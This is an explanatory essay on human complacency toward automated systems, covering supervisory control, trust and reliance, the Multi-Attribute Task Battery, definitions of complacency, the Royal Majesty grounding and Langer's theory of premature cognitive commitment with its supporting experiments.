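# Complacency toward Automation: Low Suspicion and Premature Cognitive Commitment

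## The job of watching an automated system

Complacency toward automation is low suspicion of a machine or program that appears to work, which leads people to check it less than they should. Automation here means any machine or program that does all or part of a task that a person did or could do, such as an autopilot, a ship's navigation system, or an alarm in a chemical plant. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, took up the subject largely because of aviation accidents in which a device failed and the people assigned to watch it did not notice in time. Some of them explain complacency using the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which people accept an attitude toward something without scrutiny when they first encounter it and do not reconsider that attitude when they encounter it again. Judging this explanation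 requires knowing what the job of watching involves.

### From operator to supervisor

Automation usually leaves a person in the system but gives them a different job, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, call supervisory control. The person sets up a process, watches it and adjusts it now and then, while a computer handles the control from moment to moment. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, where a supervisor gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the work as a repeating cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from what happened. In their simplest example, an elevator operator lets the doors close by themselves and presses "door open" on seeing a passenger about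 to step in. In a nuclear power plant, the electronics trigger the main emergency measures, and the human supervisor takes the follow-up actions and manages the less threatening faults.

Complacency is a problem in how operators monitor automation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more variables, the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge also doubted a classic method of keeping operators attentive, having them log the readings, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

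As automation becomes more reliable, failures get rarer, and almost every check the supervisor makes finds nothing. Reliability is the share of occasions on which the automation does its task correctly. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured it as the percentage of malfunctions that an automated monitor detected. A failure is an occasion on which the automation misses a problem or gives wrong advice, so that the person must catch it. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. A pilot who flew 1,000 hours a year for forty years would log 40,000 hours, so one would expect a single failure in about 250 such careers. The other pilots could skip every check of that system without missing a failure, so experience would not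 teach them that the checks matter.

### Errors of omission and commission

When a rare failure occurs, the supervisor can make two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no alert. A commission error is acting on incorrect automated advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a display identified it as faulty. A supervisor may also catch the problem too late. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a questionnaire on complacency, includes delayed responses among the failures that follow from poor monitoring.

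*The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, a NASA report (Prinzel, 2002), describes the crash of a Northwest Airlines jet just after take-off from Detroit on August 16, 1987, which killed 154 people. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed, and the take-off warning system that should have alerted them was not working. The accident therefore has the form of an omission error. US accident investigators attributed it to the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, on which they would have confirmed the setting, and cited the failed warning system as a contributing factor. Prinzel also attributes the accident partly to complacent reliance on the aircraft's automation. That may well be right, but it is an inference about why the crew skipped the checklist. They could also have skipped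 it because they were hurried or interrupted.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, offer the standard vocabulary for separating what people do with automation from why they do it. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person actually leaves to the automation. In the scheme they adopt, beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow.

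An operator's reliance on an automated system doesn't always match their trust in it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. A pilot with real doubts about a device may also leave it unwatched for ten minutes because everything else in the cockpit needs attention. An observer counting glances would record the same neglect from that pilot as from one who had no doubts.

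Trust can also be too high for a given machine, which Lee and See call overtrust, or too low, which they call distrust. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. How much operators check a machine depends on how trustworthy it seems to them. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that an operator who does not perceive a system as trustworthy may spend a lot of extra time checking its low-level functions, even if the system deserves more trust.

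Complacency also differs from the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer signals and react more slowly the longer a task goes on (Rann and Almor, 2025, *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*). Norman Mackworth first studied the decrement systematically, in radar operators during the Second World War. It develops with time on watch, even without automation, but a supervisor can be complacent in the first minute of a shift because complacency comes from a machine's good record.

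Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, citing Mackworth. In the same paragraph, Bainbridge also wrote that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time, but cited no experiment for this claim.

### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

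Real failures are too rare for anyone to study complacency by waiting for them. Much of the experimental evidence therefore comes from the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a desktop simulation that Comstock and Arnegard developed for NASA (*The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research*, 1992). Its tasks resemble what aircrew do in flight, but non-pilots can perform them, and the experimenter can choose between manual and automated control. The four main tasks are watching gauges, tracking a target with a joystick, managing fuel, and handling radio messages. Researchers still use the battery, and Vogl et al. (2024) describe a US Army version with the same four tasks.

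Prinzel's report describes most fully how the battery works in a complacency experiment. The experiment omits the radio task and shows the other three in separate windows on one screen. The participant does two of them by hand, and neither can be left alone for long. In the tracking window, a circle about a centimetre wide keeps drifting, and the participant uses the joystick to hold it on a small cross. In the fuel window, the two main tanks drain at 800 gallons a minute, and the participant switches eight pumps on and off to keep each tank near 2,500 gallons.

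The third task is the automated one. Four vertical gauges show the state of the engines, each with a pointer that wavers around the centre, and a green "OK" light is on. Every ten-minute block has 16 malfunctions, at unpredictable intervals of 13 to 72 seconds. In each, one pointer shifts away from the centre of its gauge.

Suppose the automation detects a fault. The pointer on the second gauge shifts, and a red warning light comes on. The participant's response keys temporarily stop working, so the participant has nothing to do. Four seconds later, the automation has corrected the fault and the light goes off.

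Now suppose the automation misses a fault. The pointer on the third gauge shifts in the same way, but the red light doesn't come on and the green light stays on. The only sign of the fault is the position of the pointer, which was already moving a little. The participant has ten seconds to notice and press the function key for that gauge (one of F1 to F4). If they press the right key, the pointer returns to the centre and stays still for a second and a half. If they do nothing, the program resets the gauge after ten seconds, and a participant who looks just afterwards sees a centred pointer and a green light, with no sign that there was a fault.

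A correct key press in time counts as a detection, and no press counts as a miss. Pressing the key for the wrong gauge is a detection error, and any other press is a false alarm. The experimenter also records how long each detection took. Prinzel combines hits and false alarms in one score, A′ (read "A prime"):

A′ = [P(hit) + (1 − P(false alarm))] / 2

A participant who never presses a key has no hits and no false alarms and scores 0.5, the same as one who catches every failure by pressing at every opportunity. Only a participant who catches every failure and raises no false alarms scores 1. The formula counts false alarms so that people can't score well just by pressing often.

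Reliability in this task is the share of the 16 malfunctions that the automation corrects. It corrects 14 (87.5%) at the high setting and 9 (56.25%) at the low setting. At the high setting, the participant has two failures to catch in ten minutes. Each lasts at most ten seconds, so a participant who glances at the gauges at a random moment has at most a one-in-thirty chance of seeing a failure. To be sure of catching both, the participant would have to look at least every ten seconds, or 60 times, and on 58 of those looks there would be nothing to fix. At the low setting there are seven failures, and the chance of seeing one in a random glance rises to at most about one in nine.

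While participants look at the gauges, the circle drifts and the tanks drain. These competing tasks affect detection. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave people the gauges alone, with no joystick and no fuel to manage, detection was very efficient. Participants also know that they are supposed to check the gauges. Prinzel told them that the automation was not fully reliable, that they had to respond to whatever it missed, and that all three tasks deserved equal attention, but did not tell them how often the automation would fail.

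The battery has limits as a model of a cockpit. Its automation fails only by missing malfunctions, never by raising false alarms or recommending the wrong action, so researchers can use the gauges to study omission errors but not commission errors. Even at the high setting, it fails about once every five minutes, which would be unacceptable in an aircraft. If people stop checking a device that fails that often, they might check a nearly perfect one even less, but that is an extrapolation.

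### From first impression to missed failure

In the explanation that draws on Langer's idea, complacency builds up in stages. A participant new to the battery sees the automation correct the first few malfunctions and, having no reason to think hard about it, forms the impression that the gauges need no attention. Each time the red light comes on and goes off, they encounter the automation in the same way as before, and the impression gets stronger. They spend less time looking at the gauges and more on the joystick and the fuel. When a pointer then shifts while the green light is on, they let ten seconds pass without pressing a key.

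The battery's standard scores measure only the last of these stages. Researchers need separate evidence for the impression, its reinforcement and the drop in checking, because a participant who is struggling with the joystick can miss a pointer even while very suspicious of the automation.

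## Complacency defined as a low index of suspicion

The best-known definition of complacency is "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion", which later researchers credit to a 1981 conference paper by Earl Wiener of the University of Miami. By this definition, a participant who misses a pointer while still suspicious of the automation has made an error but has not been complacent. A newer definition, from 2010, leaves out the state of mind and covers only how people monitor and what happens as a result. Anyone testing the explanation based on Langer's idea has to decide which kind of complacency they are trying to explain.

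### The 1976 and 1981 definitions

The older wording comes from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has collected confidential accounts of hazards from pilots and air traffic controllers since April 1976. Complacency was one of the behaviour codes its analysts used to sort these accounts, according to *Automation-induced "complacency"* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1993). It was defined as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

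Singh and colleagues cite page 23 of a 1976 work by Charles Billings and four co-authors for these words. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) describes the system's first three months, but it has only 21 numbered pages and does not define complacency. The words probably come from the coding manual, as Prinzel's attribution has it. If so, the definition began as a way to sort reports. Analysts had 1,464 reports to deal with in those three months, and a category can be good enough for filing reports without identifying the cause of an incident.

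One incident that Billings and colleagues reprinted shows how hard the definition is to apply. In May 1976 the radar data processing at the Miami air traffic control centre failed for five minutes. The "display frozen" indication failed too, so the controllers' screens looked normal. Any controller who assumed the system was working was wrong, but had good reason to assume it. Whether that assumption was "unjustified" depends on how often controllers should doubt a normal-looking screen, which the definition does not specify.

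People in aviation were already blaming accidents on complacency when Wiener took up the subject. John McDonald and William Barnhart gave a talk called "Complacency - It Kills, and Data Without Tears", which appears in the International Society of Air Safety Investigators' *Proceedings 1977*. Wiener's own title, four years later, was a question: *Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?*

Later authors disagree about whether Wiener proposed the "low index of suspicion" definition or reported it. Singh and colleagues write that he "defined" complacency this way, and so does Prinzel. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), describe him as discussing how people had defined the term and calling for experiments that would go beyond this general description. The page citations also differ: Singh and colleagues give 117, and Parasuraman and Manzey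 give 119. The second reading fits better with Wiener's title, in which he questions whether the term is useful, and with Prinzel's account that he wanted research on complacency to lead to effective countermeasures. Wiener was probably passing on a description that he found too vague, and researchers then turned it into his definition.

Two trade articles, Aerossurance's *Complacency* and AviationPros' *Only the Paranoid Survive*, quote a different passage from the same talk. According to that passage, complacency "is caused by the very things that should prevent accidents", such as experience and training, and leads to hurried checklists, shortcuts and poor judgement. If those words were Wiener's own, he was using the term to mean much more than low suspicion.

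### Suspicion of what, and low compared with what

In medicine, doctors keep a high "index of suspicion" for a disease that is rare but dangerous to miss. They readily consider it when a symptom fits, even if they don't think the patient probably has it. Applied to automation, the index describes how readily a supervisor considers that something may be wrong, which is different from how often the supervisor thinks things go wrong.

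Suppose that a navigation receiver is faulty in one hour out of 10,000, and that a strange depth reading is 200 times as likely in an hour when the receiver is faulty as in an hour when it is working. A strange reading then raises the odds of a fault from 1:9,999 to 200:9,999, a probability of about 2%. The receiver is still almost certainly fine, but if the ship is near shoals and a second instrument is within reach, a 2% chance of a fault is ample reason to check that instrument. A navigator with a high index of suspicion checks it, while one with a low index finds some other explanation for the depth or doesn't wonder about it at all. Both may have held the same correct belief about the receiver's reliability an hour earlier.

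The definition does not specify what the supervisor should suspect. The "system state" in the 1976 wording could be the state of the automation, of the engine it watches, or of the whole aircraft. ASRS still applies the word "complacency" where there is no automation. One of its bulletins describes the pilot of a small Cessna who lost engine power 1,500 feet above the ground after overlooking part of a checklist, and who blamed complacency. In an example from AviationPros, an inspector who has examined the same part a hundred times without finding damage is complacent about the part. Complacency toward automation is the narrower case in which the supervisor fails to suspect the device that is supposed to do the work or raise the alarm.

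The definition also doesn't specify what "low" is relative to. A supervisor may be less suspicious than last month or than a colleague, but last month's suspicion may have been far too high, and the colleague may be wasting time. Low suspicion is a fault only when it is lower than the device and the stakes warrant, so the definition needs a standard from outside psychology, such as the rate at which an ideal operator would check. Without one, "complacent" can describe a person who has correctly learned that a machine is very good.

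It's also unclear how long the low suspicion has to last. Wiener's phrase refers to a "state", which could come and go within a flight. Researchers who study suspicion have had to separate this state from temperament. *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation Final Report* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017) describes work for the US Air Force that used one measure of how suspicious a person is at the moment and another, made up of eleven scenarios, of how prone they are to suspicion in general. Premature cognitive commitment would need something between a momentary state and a general disposition. It has to last from one encounter with a device to the next, but it is an attitude toward that one device, so a person could hold it about an autopilot and be wary of everything else.

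### Low suspicion and high trust

Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014) argue in *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* that suspicion and trust are related but distinct, which would mean that low suspicion is not the same as high trust. They add that human factors researchers had written a great deal about trust in automation and little about suspicion. They define suspicion of information technology as uncertainty, a sense that someone may intend harm, and active thinking about what is going on, all at the same time. On this definition, suspicion also differs from distrust, because a suspicious operator is still trying to work out what is happening, while one who distrusts a controller may have already made up their mind and switched it off.

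Billings and colleagues reprinted a July 1976 report in which an airline pilot expressed both trust in a warning system and suspicion of its alarms. The pilot was landing at San Francisco when the flaps stuck, and deliberately descended faster than usual. The ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft seems about to hit the ground, loudly commanded the pilot to pull up. The pilot considered the system "of immense benefit" but thought pilots had reason to doubt any single alarm, because the same command could be triggered by the flaps, the rate of descent, or a mountain, and pilots had to guess which.

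The sense that someone may intend harm fits hacked computers better than autopilots. A pilot who doubts an altimeter rarely thinks that anyone is trying to deceive them, and if suspicion required that thought, nearly every pilot would have a low index of suspicion nearly all the time. Uncertainty and active thinking apply well to automation, but they expose a problem for the account that draws on Langer. A supervisor can fail to be suspicious either because they feel no uncertainty about the device or because they are too busy to think about it. Calhoun and colleagues studied the effect of being busy in "Too busy to be suspicious?", which examined mental load alongside the technology's reliability and people's general readiness to trust. Someone struggling with the joystick in the Multi-Attribute Task Battery might therefore show low suspicion of the gauges without having formed an attitude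 toward them.

### Defining complacency by monitoring

Parasuraman and Manzey avoid these difficulties by defining complacency through what people do. Their definition has three parts: a person is monitoring an automated system, they monitor it less often than some standard or optimal rate, and the system's performance suffers as a result, usually because the person misses a malfunction or reacts to it very late. After reviewing the experiments, they also tied complacency to settings in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for the person's attention.

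Researchers can measure most of this. Eye movements or requests for information show how often someone checks, and the task battery records what they miss. Researchers still have to set the standard themselves, as with low suspicion, but they can at least compare it with the number of checks the person made.

Under the third part of the definition, chance can determine whether poor monitoring outside the laboratory counts as complacency. Two supervisors in a chemical plant might each check a panel every five minutes when they should check it every minute. If a valve sticks during only one supervisor's shift, only that supervisor meets the definition, even though both monitored the panel equally often. Experimenters avoid this problem by giving every participant some failures to catch. Accident investigators can't, and they mostly see cases in which something failed.

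A third supervisor is quite sure that the panel never fails but reads it every minute because the procedure requires it. This person is complacent under the "low index of suspicion" definition but not under Parasuraman and Manzey's, because they check as often as they should. Parasuraman and Manzey's verdict seems better if all that matters is whether someone catches the stuck valve. But Bainbridge's worry about operators who write down readings without noticing them applies here. A supervisor who expects no failure may look at the right gauge at the right time without taking in what it shows, and a count of checks would miss that. The reverse case is the doubtful pilot who leaves a device unwatched because the rest of the cockpit is too demanding. That pilot can meet all three parts of the behavioural definition despite having plenty of suspicion.

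Singh and colleagues had already suggested a way to keep both ideas by separating complacency potential from complacent behaviour. Potential lies in a person's attitudes, such as overconfidence in automation, and leads to complacent behaviour only under other conditions, such as heavy workload or fatigue. On this account, the supervisor who checks by routine has high potential but does not behave complacently. That might change if the procedure were removed or two more panels were added. The separation also lets researchers test the prediction that people with more potential should monitor worse, which would be circular if a single word covered both the attitude and the monitoring.

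Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, notes that Singh and colleagues tied complacency potential to Langer's concept of premature cognitive commitment. The two concepts match only loosely. Singh and colleagues measured complacency potential with a questionnaire about automation in everyday life, which includes the statement that cash machines save people time compared with a bank teller. A person can agree with that and still check the cash they receive. A general liking for automation may make it easier to accept a new device without scrutiny, but it isn't the same as having accepted one that way.

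### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The *Royal Majesty*, the cruise ship that Lee and See cite as a case of overtrust, is a hard test for all of these definitions because its officers kept checking. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, reconstructed the voyage from the crew's point of view. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9, 1995, after the navigator had tested the equipment and found it in perfect order. Within an hour, the GPS receiver's antenna cable came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. Such an estimate gradually becomes less accurate as wind and current push the ship sideways.

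The receiver's alarm lasted less than a second, sounded like a digital wristwatch, and came during the busiest part of the departure. The receiver also showed two codes, "DR" and "SOL", in characters about one-sixth the size of the position figures. Its screen measured 7.5 by 9 centimetres and stood on a chart table at the back of the bridge, behind a curtain. The codes stayed on the screen for 34 hours, longer than the 24 hours that Lee and See give for the drift.

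The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and would have sounded an alarm at the front console if this had differed too much from the GPS position. But it regularly updated the estimate with data from the GPS receiver, which labeled its estimated positions the same way as real satellite positions. The autopilot was therefore comparing two wrong positions from the same source, so they always agreed.

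The officers plotted the ship's position at the chart table, as officers customarily do every half-hour or hour, using the position on the GPS screen. The autopilot was steering by the same figures, so the plots put the ship where it was supposed to be. Lützhöft and Dekker point out that the officers were attending to the display. They saw a position because they were looking for one.

The officers seem to have had a low index of suspicion toward the GPS. Several testified that they relied on it and regarded the other systems as backups. They knew it could switch to dead reckoning, because parts of the ship had sometimes blocked the antenna for a few minutes, but moving the antenna in February had largely fixed that. None of them had imagined a complete loss of signal. It is harder to say whether they were too unsuspicious. The receiver had performed well for years, and this was every officer's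 first ship with an integrated bridge, on which they had about a month or less of on-the-job training. It is difficult to find in this the self-satisfaction that the 1976 definition requires.

Whether the officers were complacent under the behavioural definition depends on what counts as a check. They met a standard of one plotted position an hour, but fell far short of one comparison an hour with a source independent of the GPS. The second standard makes more sense, because plotting a failed receiver's positions more often would not have revealed the error. So a definition based on how often people monitor also needs to specify what the monitoring could have found. Suspicion becomes useful again here, because an officer who thought the GPS might be wrong would have had a reason to check another source.

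### Complacency as a folk label

US accident investigators concluded that the officers had missed repeated indications that the ship was off its track. Lützhöft and Dekker object that such conclusions blame people's motivation, as if trying harder would have prevented the accident, and don't explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. Dekker also objected to the word "complacency" itself. *Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) uses automation-induced complacency as its main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that people mistake for a scientific one.

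Their first complaint is that people who explain an error by complacency replace one label with another instead of breaking the idea down into things they can measure. SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, lists terms that have been used in this way, including overconfidence, self-satisfaction, loss of situation awareness (losing track of what is going on) and "low index of suspicion". The complaint has some merit for "low index of suspicion". If the only evidence that an officer had low suspicion is that the officer missed the failure, the term renames the miss without explaining it.

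Dekker and Hollnagel also argue that no observation could count against an explanation of this kind. For example, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* plotted positions but took them all from one instrument, and an investigator can call them complacent for that. If they had plotted none, an investigator could have called them complacent for not checking, so neither outcome tests the explanation.

Their remaining criticism is that people stretch the word to situations it was never meant for, and this is easy to support. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992) suggested in its bulletin for pilots that quiet jet cockpits with slightly wider and more comfortable seats favoured complacency more than the noisy cockpits of the past. Comfort, a good safety record and a forgotten item on a Cessna checklist may all be related to accidents, but it would be surprising if they all led to accidents through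 the same mental state.

David Woods is often grouped with Dekker and Hollnagel in this dispute, but Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, criticize something else, the practice of dividing work between people and machines by listing what each does better. They argue that automation changes the work that remains and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. That suggests a different explanation for the *Royal Majesty* grounding. The integrated bridge moved navigation from the chart table to the front console and made the chart a backup, and the officers adapted to this arrangement. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, extend the criticism to their whole field. They accuse it of treating people as components of a work system, which would make a complacent operator the component that investigators judge to be faulty.

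Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to the two earlier papers by defending the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, citing a large body of experiments on each. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from performance, so claims about them can be shown to be false. This is a good answer for trust, because a researcher can test whether operators who rate a machine as trustworthy rely on it more than others do. If they don't, trust does not explain reliance. Complacency is not one of the three concepts, and the defence applies to it only if someone measures it as carefully.

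Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 definition partly meets Dekker and Hollnagel's call for less attention to inferred states of mind and more to performance. In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Dekker still criticised Parasuraman and Manzey's model, which links complacency to biased attention and a loss of situation awareness, as circular, and cited John Flach's 1995 warning about such reasoning. The criticism holds against anyone who uses the behavioural definition as an explanation. If complacency means monitoring too little and missing a failure, it can't also be the reason someone monitored too little.

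Researchers can test this account by measuring suspicion before anything fails. An experimenter could ask participants in the battery how likely the automation is to miss a fault, record how often they look at the gauges, and then have the automation miss one. If the people who suspect least look at the gauges as often as everyone else, low suspicion does not explain poor checking. Poor checking does not explain the misses if these people look less often but catch as many faults. Either result would count against the account that starts from Langer's idea, but an investigator who starts with a ship that has already run aground cannot obtain either one.

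## Langer's theory of premature cognitive commitment

Measuring suspicion before a failure can show that it is low, but not how it became low. Premature cognitive commitment is one explanation. Benzion Chanowitz and Ellen Langer introduced the concept in a 1981 paper. Langer's own examples are about illness, old age and where to place a fork, although Prinzel writes that she developed the concept to help explain automation-induced complacency.

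Langer, a Harvard psychologist, began studying in the 1970s how much of their everyday behaviour people do without paying attention to what is in front of them. *Psychology's own mindfulness* (2019), a history of this research, places it directly in line with the theoretical priorities of the time. Her work also challenged colleagues, since many theories in social psychology assumed that people think about the information they receive before acting on it.

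### Mindlessness and its two routes

Langer's broader term is mindlessness, which she defines in *Mindful Learning* (2000) as relying on distinctions drawn in the past instead of noticing what is new in the present. She once bumped into a mannequin and apologized to it, according to Harvard Gazette's *Ellen Langer's state of mindfulness* (2018). A more dangerous example is a driver who learned to pump the brakes on a slippery road in an older car and still does so in one with antilock brakes, without noticing that the reason for pumping is gone. Antilock brakes work best if the driver holds the pedal down.

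According to Langer, people become mindless in two ways. One is repetition, as when someone has driven a route so often that they can do it without thinking. The other is a single exposure, when a person hears something once, doesn't ask how else it could be understood, and treats it as settled from then on.

In *Creativity and the Evolution of Culture*, a 1999 lecture, Langer (2001) illustrated single exposure with a dinner at which the host had put the fork on the right of the plate. She could think of many reasons to put it there, but she felt as if someone had broken a national law and had to stop herself from moving it until the meal began. She traced the feeling to her mother, who had told her where the fork goes without any discussion. However, she had presumably seen forks on the left at thousands of meals since then, so repetition could have produced the same feeling.

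In *Matters of Mind* (1992), Langer compares mindlessness with habit, overlearning and automatic processing, and says the main difference is that mindlessness can result from a single exposure. She also says that even controlled processing, which takes deliberate effort, can be mindless. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* might be an example, since they plotted their positions conscientiously but took every one from the same receiver.

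The two routes lead to different predictions. If repetition causes mindlessness, people should start out attentive and become less so as uneventful encounters accumulate, and the first encounter should matter no more than the tenth. If a single exposure is enough, the first encounter should matter most, and people could be inattentive from the second one on. To test the single-exposure route, a researcher has to vary what people see or hear at the start and keep everything afterwards the same. A study that gives everyone the same start and tracks the decline in their attention over an hour can only provide evidence about repetition.

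### How a first impression becomes fixed

Langer illustrates the mechanism with a belief about ageing. A 15-year-old hears that old people lose their memory. This has no bearing on life at 15, so the teenager has no reason to ask whether it happens to everyone, how much, or why, and remembers it as true of all old people. Fifty years later the belief has become personally important, but it doesn't occur to the person to question it. They expect their memory to fail, and Langer thinks this expectation can contribute to the failure.

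Prinzel quotes a similar description from Langer's 1989 book *Mindfulness*. An impression that someone has no reason to think about critically "settles unobtrusively into our minds" until a similar sight or sound calls it up. By then the impression may matter a great deal, but most people don't reconsider it. The commitment is premature because people settle on one meaning before they know why they will need the information.

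In the lecture, Langer contrasts mindlessness with Freud's unconscious, in which people avoid thoughts they can't bear. Mindless people have no such motive. They could look at the matter again, but it doesn't occur to them. Langer also says that going back to such information is very hard, as it was with the fork, and that prevention is better because "cure is a very difficult thing". These remarks fit together only loosely. If the obstacle is just that nobody thinks to reconsider, one well-timed prompt should be enough. But if the old impression still feels right after people have reconsidered it, a prompt may change what they say without changing what they do.

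Langer names several conditions that encourage premature commitment. *Matters of Mind* mentions three: someone states the information in absolute terms, an authority gives it, or it seems irrelevant at the time. All three hold when a doctor tells a healthy teenager that old people lose their memory. Prinzel, drawing on the 1989 book, lists routine, repetition and extremes of workload. The first three conditions describe how information first arrives, so they belong to the single-exposure route, while routine and repetition describe what happens over many encounters. A heavy workload could matter at either point, because someone with too much to do has little time to question a new claim or reconsider an old one.

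Prinzel's version of the theory for automation contains a similar mixture, because in it each later encounter with a device reinforces the first impression. This reinforcement resembles the repetition route. In the passage Prinzel quotes, Langer says only that a later encounter calls up the impression, not that it strengthens it. The automation account therefore needs separate evidence that first impressions persist and that uneventful encounters strengthen them.

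### The 1981 experiment with an invented disorder

Chanowitz and Langer tested the single-exposure route by inventing a disorder, in an experiment Langer described in her 1999 lecture. Participants read about "chromosyntosis", which, like colour-blindness, people could supposedly have without knowing. Some read that 80% of the people tested had it, which made it likely that they had it too. Others read that only 10% had it, so they had little reason to think it concerned them. The researchers also asked half of each group to think about what having the disorder would be like, in case they thought of something that could help people who had it.

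The researchers expected three of the four resulting groups to think about what they had read, either because it seemed relevant or because someone had asked them to. Participants in the fourth group had read the 10% figure and had not been asked to think about anything, so they had no reason to examine the information.

All the participants then took a test for the disorder, scored it themselves, and found that they had it. Next they took tests of abilities that people with chromosyntosis were supposed to lack. The fourth group did less than half as well as the others. The researchers also asked the participants what they knew about the disorder and found that all four groups had learned the same information.

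That is a very large effect for changing one percentage and one instruction. Langer gave the result in the lecture without group sizes or scores, and a finding of "less than half as well" would be much more reliable with a hundred people in each group than with ten.

The check on what people had learned helps to rule out the alternative explanation that the fourth group paid less attention and learned the material badly. Poor learning would also be an odd explanation, because someone who had barely taken in which abilities the disorder affects should have had less to worry about in the tests and done better than the others. However, the check could only detect differences that its questions covered. For example, two people can both report that the disorder impairs a certain ability when only one of them noticed that the impairment might be mild.

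Lowered expectations are harder to rule out, because they are part of the theory. Langer thinks the participants did badly because they expected to, and that expectations did much more harm in the fourth group because its members had accepted the information without question. But they had also received the most surprising news. They had read that nine people in ten were free of the disorder and then found out that they were not, whereas those who had read the 80% figure learned that they were like most people. Surprise alone can't explain the result, because the other 10% group was equally surprised and performed well. But that group had spent time imagining life with the disorder and may have thought of ways to cope with it. If bad news hurts performance only when it is both unexpected and unprepared for, the fourth group should do worst and the other three about equally well, which is also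 what Langer's theory predicts.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same description, without a percentage, and then telling half of them at diagnosis that the disorder is rare. Everyone would have taken in the description under the same conditions, so Langer's theory gives no reason for the two groups to differ. If the people who were told that the disorder is rare did much worse, surprise would be the better explanation.

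Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the 1981 experiment, but Langer has described other supporting results. In one study from the lecture, she compared the memory of old and young people from mainland China, deaf people, and hearing people in the United States. She chose the first two groups because, in her view, their cultures don't hold that memory gets worse with age. The older deaf participants outperformed the older hearing ones. This fits the idea that an early belief about ageing does harm later, but deaf and hearing people differ in many other ways that could affect a memory test, and the comparison doesn't show whether the hearing participants had accepted the belief uncritically. Langer's experiment with Alison Piper is closer to the 1981 design. In it, people found a new use for an object only if the researchers had told them what it "could be" instead of what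 it is.

Even if the 1981 result is sound, the participants' situation was quite different from that of a supervisor watching a panel. The participants accepted a claim about their own abilities and then did badly on tests of those abilities. They didn't have to decide whether to check anything.

### The photocopier study

The best-known evidence for mindlessness concerns the other route, repetition. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) argued that people in conversation often follow a script, a sequence of events learned from many similar occasions. When someone asks for a small favour and gives a reason, the script is to agree. If people follow the script without listening, it shouldn't matter whether the reason makes sense.

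An experimenter approached 120 adults at a photocopier in the Graduate Center of the City University of New York, just as they were about to pay for their copies, and asked to use the machine first to copy either 5 or 20 pages. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard either an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a photocopier, or a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more.

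| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 people | 94% of 16 people |
| Big favour | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 people | 42% of 24 people |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but only the real reason seemed to help with big ones. The researchers took this as a sign that people start to think when a favour inconveniences them.

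This famous result rests on small numbers. In the small-favour groups, 14 of 15 people agreed after the empty reason and 9 of 15 agreed after no reason. For big favours, the advantage of the real reason was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The assignment of people to small or big favours was also not fully random, because it depended partly on how many pages each person had brought to the machine. A person with two pages to copy would nearly always have been in the big-favour group, and may have been more impatient to begin with.

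In a second experiment, Langer and colleagues tested the idea by mail. They sent a pointless questionnaire, with items such as whether the subway or the bus is more enjoyable, to 40 Manhattan physicians and 40 people picked at random from the telephone directory. Some cover letters had what the researchers considered a normal form, either a signed request or an unsigned demand. The others were signed demands or unsigned requests. Physicians returned 55% of the questionnaires with normal letters and 32% of the others, while people from the directory returned 20% and 37%. The researchers had expected the form of the letter to matter only to the physicians, who would have had more experience of such mail. After seeing the results, they suggested that people from the directory might be used to a different kind of letter, from employers. That's possible, but it needed a new test, which is partly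 why they ran a third experiment, with office memos.

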